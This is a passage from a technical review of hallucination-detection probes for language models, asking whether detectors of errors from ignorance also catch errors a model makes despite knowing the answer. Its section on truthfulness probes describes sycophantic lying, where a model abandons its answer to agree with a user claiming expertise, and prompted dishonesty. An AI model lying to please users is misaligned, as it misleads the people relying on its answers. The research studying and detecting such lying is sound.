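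A study can control for the effect of the questions by drawing both kinds of error from the same topics and question forms, and by running a question-only classifier through the same transfer test as the probe. If that classifier shows a similar transfer gap, the questions are enough to explain the result. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* nearly does the first, because all its questions ask for a choice between two scientists. On these questions, a probe modelled on Aiersilan's scored 0.73 where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct knew the relevant facts and 0.65 on the full set.

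Changing the prompt can also shift every hidden state, which can look like a failure to transfer, so the two-by-two test uses the same prompt for all answers. A mixture of prompts also works if every group of answers has the same proportion of each prompt. Testing a probe under a new prompt, on the same kind of error it was trained on, would directly show how much the change of prompt lowers its performance.

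### Popularity

Errors from ignorance tend to concern obscure subjects, so a detector can catch them by measuring obscurity. Suppose 80% of correct answers, 80% of knowledge-present errors and 20% of knowledge-absent errors concern famous subjects. A detector that flags every obscure subject has these AUROCs:

- knowledge-absent errors: (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80
- knowledge-present errors: (1 + 0.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0.50

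The detector appears to fail completely at transferring because it never learned a sign of error that could transfer. Among famous subjects alone, it scores 0.50 on both kinds of error. Researchers can control for popularity by comparing answers about equally popular subjects, using a measure such as Wikipedia page views, in both training and testing. A detector trained this way can't use obscurity, so it may learn a sign that does transfer.

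The popularity of the answer options also matters. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions with popular wrong options. On one dataset, when the models picked a highly popular option, their average confidence was 0.52 and their accuracy was under 0.03. About 29% of the errors were on questions that the same model got right when every wrong option was less popular than the correct one. The paper concludes that ignorance alone can't explain many of these failures. But a model that always chose the most popular option would show the same pattern without knowing any of the answers. Classifying these errors as made despite knowing the answer therefore requires a separate test of the model's knowledge.

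### Answer length

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones and that length alone often detects errors as well as more sophisticated methods. If a model gives long answers when it is ignorant but a short one, such as "Pacific Ocean", when it errs despite knowing the answer, a probe that has learned to flag long answers will detect only the errors from ignorance.

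Labelling errors can add to the problem. Exact matching may mark a correct answer wrong when it appears inside a long sentence, and a detector that flags long answers then gets credit for finding an error. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias shared by the detector and the labelling method shifts AUROC consistently in one direction, so collecting more data won't remove the shift.

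Limiting answer length helps rule out length as an explanation, as does scoring answers of similar length separately. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into four equal groups by length and reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for its detector in all four. The AUROC for the longest tenth of answers was 0.87, but that group had only 31 answers.

Another check is whether a detector's score still correlates with length after controlling for correctness. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a confidence score based on the first token of the answer. For Llama on PopQA, the correlation shrank from −0.16 to −0.02, so most of it arose because score and length were both related to correctness. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained.

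In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove all such cues at once. They appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Each answer appears with both words, so neither the answer nor the appended word alone predicts the label. They trained the probes on TriviaQA, using three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. On two new datasets, these probes beat ordinary ones in five of six tests, for example scoring 0.74 against 0.65 for Gemma-2-2b-it on HaluEval.

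The method doesn't fully remove the shortcuts. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones will be correct 70% of the time, using only length and the appended word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their nonlinear probes might combine cues this way. Their probes also read a different token than ordinary probes do, which could account for some of the improvement.

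### Certainty

Errors a model makes despite knowing the answer may be hard to detect simply because the model is confident in them. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) grouped questions by how often the names in the question and answer occur together. When the names occurred together more often, models were more confident in their answers, including wrong ones, and every detector tested did worse. In the highest-frequency group, most detectors were barely better than chance.

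A researcher can control for certainty by pairing errors of the two kinds that have similar answer probability and semantic entropy. But ignorance may itself make a model less certain, in which case this control removes part of the difference being studied. It is therefore useful to have both the unmatched results, which show how a detector will do in practice, and the matched results, which show whether the kinds differ in anything besides certainty. The same applies to controlling for popularity.

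### Two studies of hallucination neurons

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about transfer. Both build on earlier work that found a set of MLP neurons, under 0.1% of the total, whose activity predicts errors. Both studies measure how much each neuron contributes to the hidden state, then fit a linear classifier with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* found that hallucination neurons do not generalize across subject areas. Its classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 when tested on the subject area they were trained on, but 0.563 when tested on a different one. With Nemotron-4B, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgments, far below chance (0.5).

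In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on three question sets and found positive transfer in every direction between them. The sets include BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions, and NQ-Open, which contains questions from web searches.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
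| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The TriviaQA classifier did better on BioASQ than on TriviaQA, but one trained on BioASQ did better still, leaving a transfer gap of 0.10. Across the whole table, classifiers averaged 0.83 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.73 on another. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the loss, 0.10 or 0.22, and several differences in study design could explain it.

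| | *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Trivia, law, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgments and flaws in code | Factual questions |
| Answers | Some free, many chosen from fixed options | Free |
| Questions kept | Questions the model gets right or wrong | Only those it gets right, or wrong, in all ten attempts |
| Models in the transfer test | Five | One |

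The selection of questions matters most here. A model that fails a question ten times out of ten most likely doesn't know the answer, so Cavus and colleagues probably tested transfer between errors from ignorance on different topics. They also counted refusals as wrong, and refusals may look alike on any topic. Their result is encouraging for detecting ignorance across datasets but provides little evidence about errors made despite knowledge.

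*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* interprets the scores below chance as evidence that the same neurons signal errors in one area and correct answers in another. But the answer options are fixed, so a simpler possible explanation is that the classifier has learned only to recognise a particular answer, such as "yes". Such a classifier would score 0.75 on the code task if 80% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones were "yes", and 0.25 on moral judgments if the figures there were 20% and 70%. Some scores are also noisy because the tests had as few as 26 answers. With 13 right and 13 wrong, a useless detector would typically score between 0.27 and 0.73.

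Classifiers can also use different neurons and still detect the same signal. The classifiers for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared no neurons, yet each worked on the other's questions. Of the 22 neurons chosen across the three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons left out, so the selection was partly arbitrary. Vankadaru and colleagues found that 500 random neurons from the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detected medical errors almost as well as their best probe, at 0.859 against 0.863.

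Whether a detector appears to carry over also depends on the metric. The BioASQ classifier had an AUROC of 0.626 on TriviaQA but an accuracy of only 50%, averaged over right and wrong answers, because its threshold did not suit the new questions.

### Why failed transfer can hide a shared direction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model represents truth along many directions. Some separate true from false for almost any kind of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one. A probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mix of these directions.

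The main tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes transferred well between five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethics. They mostly failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. But one probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

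The toy case from earlier shows how this can happen. Correct answers centre on (0, 0), and errors of two kinds centre on (2, 2) and (2, −2), with variance 1 in every direction. A probe trained on either kind scores 0.98 on that kind and 0.50 on the other, where the contributions of the two coordinates cancel. Training on both kinds gives w = (2, 0), a shared direction that neither single-kind probe learned, and it scores 0.92 on each kind.

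Ying and colleagues could predict which probes would transfer by comparing their weights. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.56). An adjusted version explained 98%:

adjusted cosine = w_A·Σw_B / ( √(w_A·Σw_A) × √(w_B·Σw_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each pair of numbers in the hidden state varies together. The adjustment gives less weight to directions in which the hidden states barely vary. For example, if w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. But if the first number in the hidden state has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the adjusted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83.

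The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the 98% less surprising. Probes tested on their own kind were nearly perfect, so any probe whose scores agreed with theirs was bound to do well. The match could be looser for knowledge-present errors, where even a probe trained on them may do poorly. Calculating the adjusted cosine also requires labelled examples of the new kind of error to train a probe on, so it is more useful for explaining a transfer result than for replacing the test.

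Poor transfer between two kinds of error therefore doesn't prove that they lack a shared direction. Nor does successful joint training prove that they share a single sign of falsehood. If the two kinds centre on (3, 0) and (0, 3), they have nothing in common, but the direction (1, 1) detects both with an AUROC of 0.93. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions they found could be such combinations. Changing hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B along most of the specific directions made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while changing them along the general direction made it favour correct answers less.

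None of these experiments compares errors a model makes despite knowing the answer with errors it makes from ignorance. Sycophantic lying comes closest, since the model abandons the answer it gives when the prompt contains only the question. But that first answer may be wrong, and the user is openly pushing for another.

### A matched design

A model can't make both kinds of error on the same question, because it either knows the answer or doesn't. The closest possible comparison is between errors on similar questions.

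1. Choose a few question forms, such as "Where was X born?", and put all questions about any one subject in either the training set or the test set.
2. Label what the model knows with the strict checks described earlier, then collect every answer under the same altered prompts.
3. Build groups of three: a knowledge-present error, a knowledge-absent error and a correct answer. Within a group, the question form, prompt and answer length should be the same, and the popularity of the subject and answer should be similar.
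4. Train simple classifiers on the question text, the answer text, and the measures of length and popularity. If any of them can separate the three kinds of answer, the matching needs more work.
5. Run the two-by-two test on these groups, then repeat it with groups that also match on certainty.
6. Test each probe on its own kind of error from another dataset, to see how large the transfer gap is next to an ordinary change of data.

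Knowledge-absent errors are far more common, so many knowledge-present errors should have a close match among them. Llama-3.1-8B makes 842 knowledge-present errors on TriviaQA with truthful prompts. If half of these have a match, a 70/30 split leaves about 125 groups for testing, and an AUROC near 0.7 would have a margin of error of about ±0.06.

| Transfer gap before matching | Transfer gap after matching | Likely explanation |
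|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | The matched factors caused most of the gap |
| Large | Large | The kinds of error differ, or an unmeasured factor does |
| Near zero | Large | The other factors were hiding a difference |

A gap near zero is informative only if, after matching, the probes still detect the kind of error they were trained on. Matching also tends to select unusual cases. A knowledge-absent error about a famous person, given with high certainty, is more like the error about the footballer's father than the one about Brenda Johnston's birthplace, so the result may not hold for ordinary errors from ignorance.

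Random assignment would control for factors nobody thought to measure. A researcher could invent several thousand people, train a model on the same number of facts about each, and include the birthplace for a random half. The model would then be equally familiar with all the names. Altered prompts could induce errors about the birthplaces it had learned, and questions about the other birthplaces would produce errors from ignorance. The main weakness is that a model may recall facts from brief extra training differently from facts it learned throughout its original training.

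## Building a detector that covers both kinds

Anyone who needs a detector before such an experiment has been run can choose among several methods. The easiest to try changes only the training data.

### Reweighting the training data

Errors from ignorance are so common that a probe trained on the natural mixture may learn to detect little else. In the two-number toy case, training on more of the errors made despite knowing the answer largely fixed this, and the probe became only slightly worse at detecting errors from ignorance.

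Simhi and colleagues tried a narrower version on real models, using the probe whose training set was 65% errors the model made with high certainty despite knowing the answer. The probe improved the CM-Score by 1–5%, which they call slight, and they don't report a separate score for errors from ignorance.

Part of the gain may come from the probe flagging more answers overall rather than from better detection. The probe uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of an error, and that estimate rises when errors make up more of the training set. Going from 50% errors to 65% multiplies the odds by 65/35, or 1.86, so an answer that used to score 0.50 now scores about 0.65. The probe then flags more answers of every kind, even if it ranks them as before, and the CM-Score doesn't count false alarms. A fair comparison would set both probes to flag the same share of correct answers, then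 count the errors each one catches.

Oversampling also adds no new errors. Mistral-7B-v0.3 makes about 765 knowledge-present errors on TriviaQA under realistic prompts, and about 18% of them have a high token probability. If half of those are used for testing, roughly 67 remain for training. Each would appear about ten times in a training set of 1,000 answers, and the probe could learn quirks of those few questions. Collecting errors under more prompts is slower but gives the probe new examples.

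### Training specialists

A single linear probe has to use the same direction for every error. Mixture-of-Probes, a four-step method from Luo and colleagues, instead trains two probes, one for question-anchored answers and one for answer-anchored answers.

1. Sort the training answers into the two groups by blocking attention to the question's key words.
2. Train one probe on each group.
3. Train a third probe, the gate, to predict an answer's group from its unmodified hidden state.
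4. Combine the outputs:

chance of error = π × p_Q + (1 − π) × p_A

Here p_Q and p_A are the two specialists' estimates, and π is the gate's estimated probability that the answer is question-anchored. If p_Q is 0.2 and p_A is 0.7, the result is 0.25 when π is 0.9 and 0.60 when π is 0.2.

Pathway Reweighting changes the hidden states before a probe reads them. During detection only, it multiplies the attention from the answer's key words to the question's key words by 1 + s, where

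s = π × α_Q − (1 − π) × α_A

Training adjusts the probe and the positive numbers α_Q and α_A for each layer, but not the language model's weights. Question-anchored answers then draw more on the question, and answer-anchored answers draw less on it. The method requires identifying the key words, which Luo and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

| Detector (AUROC, Llama-3-8B) | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
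|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single probe | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Two ordinary probes combined | 0.891 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.712 |
| Specialists with a random gate | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.799 | 0.666 |
| Mixture-of-Probes | 0.921 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.746 |
| Pathway Reweighting | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.878 | 0.791 |

Luo and colleagues report gains of up to 10% in AUROC. A random gate, which sends answers to probes at random, does worse than a single probe, so matching each answer to the right specialist probe matters. But Mixture-of-Probes beats two ordinary probes by only 0.01 to 0.03. For Llama-3-70B, Pathway Reweighting beats a single probe by just 0.03 to 0.04.

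None of these scores separates knowledge-present from knowledge-absent errors. If 90% of the PopQA errors came from ignorance, a rise of 0.038 on those errors alone would produce the whole 0.034 gain of Mixture-of-Probes. This is plausible because question-anchored answers tend to concern popular subjects and to be correct, so the gate's output is a clue to whether the model lacks the fact. A false answer about Obama's birthplace would probably go to the specialist that saw mostly correct answers in training.

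A builder could use the same procedure with different labels. One specialist would train on errors the model makes despite knowing the answer, and the other on errors it makes from ignorance, with the same correct answers for both. The gate would predict whether the model knows the fact. None of these experiments tests that version.

### Removing keywords

The detector from Tong and colleagues blanks out phrases in the question one at a time, deletes the most influential one and then tests the rest again.

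The second round helps because the deletion affects errors and correct answers differently. In one example, the model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. After the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" was deleted, it preferred Hawking by 0.33. In another, the model correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63, and deleting the strongest phrase left a near tie. The misleading phrase had outweighed the model's support for Hawking, but the model had no strong support for a rival to Yamanaka.

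A test on 91 errors supports this explanation. Blanking the phrase that favoured the wrong person raised the share of right answers from 38% to 52%, while blanking a random phrase of the same length left it at 38%.

The method has practical drawbacks. It needs two rounds of blanking, although first using attention or gradients to pick likely phrases cuts the work by 36–47% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and lowers the AUROC by at most 0.007 on the four main datasets. Without a second candidate answer, the AUROC on questions whose facts the model knows fell from 0.90 to 0.87 for Llama and from 0.86 to 0.76 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The classifier is also already partly a probe, since 80 of its 127 inputs come from hidden states.

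### Matching detectors to failures

Tong and colleagues sort errors into four types and recommend a detector for each. They first check whether the model has the relevant knowledge, then ask the original question six more times. If the model passes the check but answers wrongly five or six times, they label the error "distraction". They label it "unstable inference" if two to four of the answers are wrong.

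| Type of failure | Recommended signal | ScientistQA, facts known | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Uncertainty or hidden states | 15% | 21% | 37% |
| Wrong knowledge | Outside evidence | 0% | 7% | 48% |
| Distraction by a competing association | Keyword removal | 57% | 47% | 11% |
| Unstable inference | Uncertainty or hidden states | 26% | 20% | 2% |

Each ScientistQA question requires choosing between two scientists, and GSM8K consists of school math problems. The next table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same three sets.

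| Detector | ScientistQA, facts known | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.747 | 0.949 |
| Hidden-state probe modelled on Aiersilan's | 0.730 | 0.806 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers | 0.593 | 0.790 | 0.747 |
| MiniCheck, which compares answers with a text | 0.926 | 0.506 | 0.823 |

Tong and colleagues argue that the mix of failures explains which detector does best. Their evidence is indirect, because they score each detector on whole datasets rather than on each type of failure. TriviaQA doesn't fit their explanation, since keyword removal scores highest there even though distraction causes only 11% of the errors.

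The test's design may explain this. On TriviaQA, the model chose between the reference answer and a prepared wrong one, and the detector used both candidates. Whenever the model was wrong, the other candidate was the reference answer, so any sign of which candidate was the prepared one would have helped the detector. In a matched comparison, hiding the other candidate lowered the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.896.

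### Combining detectors

On GSM8K, a logistic regression reached 0.821 by combining the scores of keyword removal and SelfCheckGPT, which scored 0.732 and 0.783 respectively on their own. Combining keyword removal with a hidden-state probe helped less, reaching 0.747 against 0.736 for the probe alone. On ScientistQA, adding SelfCheckGPT to keyword removal brought no gain. The training data for such a combination should balance the two kinds of error, or the combination will favour whichever detector is best at finding errors made from ignorance.

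A simpler rule flags an answer if either detector does. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests this with two uncertainty scores on Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, a model that reads images as well as text. The scores caught 88.5% and 90.6% of hallucinations separately, and 92.4% together. If their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught about 99%, so the two scores mostly missed the same errors. The rule also adds false alarms, since two detectors that each flag 5% of correct answers will together flag between 5% and 10%.

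Probes and output signals seem to miss different errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) classifies the confident errors that models make on questions about financial reports. A probe had its largest advantage over output signals on computation errors and wrong signs, but no consistent advantage when the answer was off by a power of ten.

For errors a model makes despite knowing the answer, the most useful second detector may be the model itself. A program can ask it the question again without the surrounding instructions and flag the original answer if the two answers disagree. Mistral-7B-v0.3 would then answer "Indian Ocean", and the program would flag its original answer, "Pacific Ocean". This method is almost guaranteed to succeed on a test set, because the labels come from the same kind of re-asking. A fair test therefore uses a plain prompt that wasn't used for labelling. The method also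 needs a question that makes sense on its own, which many real requests don't contain.

### When the evidence has to come from outside

Asking the model the same question again won't reveal an error that it repeats every time. Suppose a model's training text often named Roy Keane as Manchester United's longest-serving captain. Recalling that false statement could involve the same steps as recalling a true one. The model would attend strongly to the club's name, give "Keane" a high probability and repeat it in every sample. A detector that reads only the model can't distinguish this answer from a correct one if nothing inside the model differs between them.

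Real cases are less extreme, because the same model may also have read about Bryan Robson. *Too Consistent to Detect* measures how much information is left in errors where all 15 sampled answers match the greedy one in meaning. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, while probes trained on errors of this type reached 0.75 to 0.86. Most such errors would count as knowledge-absent under the six-answer check, even though they show none of the usual uncertainty.

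The same paper adds a second model that reads the question and the finished answer:

score = (1 − λ) × score from the answering model's probe + λ × score from the second model's probe

The weight λ is the value that works best on held-out answers. The second model raised the AUROC by an average of 0.057 on consistent errors and 0.028 on the others, across the eight combinations of model and question set. When Qwen2.5-72B read the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's own hidden states added nothing.

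A second model helps because it usually makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A misconception that is common in training text could still cause both models to make the same error.

Checking against documents can settle such cases if the documents contain the answer. Given full profiles of the scientists, MiniCheck reached 0.987 on all of ScientistQA, where keyword removal scored 0.794, but MiniCheck was at chance on GSM8K. Retrieval doesn't fully solve the problem, since Kim and colleagues found that confabulations were the hardest errors to correct even with external knowledge. Of the 91 papers they audited, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether rewording the question was enough.

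Outside checks cost money, so builders may want to use them selectively. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) calls a second model only when the first model's sampled answers agree moderately. This saves effort on ordinary errors, but it accepts an answer like "Keane" without a check because the sampled answers agree. To catch such errors, a system also needs to check some confident answers, perhaps those where a mistake would do the most harm.

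### Accepting a detector for use

Whatever the design, the builder needs evidence that the detector works on the model and prompts it will face.

1. **Collect the model's own errors.** Use questions with known answers, the deployed prompt and the deployed decoding settings. Llama-3.1-8B made knowledge-present errors on 3.5% of all TriviaQA questions with truthful prompts, so finding 200 takes about 5,700 questions.
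2. **Label them.** Use the strict criteria described earlier, with separate groups for half-known questions and refusals. Running the six-answer check on the wrong answers only cuts the total from about 40,000 short answers to about 18,000.
3. **Report each group separately.** Give the AUROC with its confidence interval, the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers flagged. Score high-certainty errors on their own as well.
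4. **Set the threshold on the weaker kind.** Choose it on half of the data and measure the results on the other half. With 100 errors, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of about ±8 percentage points.
5. **Repeat after every model update.** Collect new errors instead of reusing the old list.

The fourth step can show that a detector isn't good enough. Suppose its scores follow bell curves of equal width, and its AUROC is 0.93 on knowledge-absent errors and 0.69 on knowledge-present ones.

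| Threshold chosen to catch | Knowledge-absent errors caught | Knowledge-present errors caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of knowledge-absent errors | 80% | 29% | 11% |
| 50% of knowledge-present errors | 92% | 50% | 24% |
| 80% of knowledge-present errors | 99% | 80% | 56% |

In 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B would make about 35 knowledge-present errors and give about 625 correct answers. The strictest threshold in the table would catch 28 of those errors and flag about 350 correct answers. If the application can't tolerate that many false alarms, the detector fails on knowledge-present errors, and lowering the threshold won't help. The builder then has to add another signal, such as the plain-prompt check, or tell users that the detector covers only errors from ignorance.

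Updating a model can make a detector that tested well less reliable, because the update changes the hidden states that a probe reads and the facts the model knows. An update can also change how confident the model is when it is wrong, as instruction tuning did for Mistral, so an old certainty threshold may let many more errors through. A new system prompt also calls for retesting, because even a small change of wording can change which errors the model makes despite knowing the answer.
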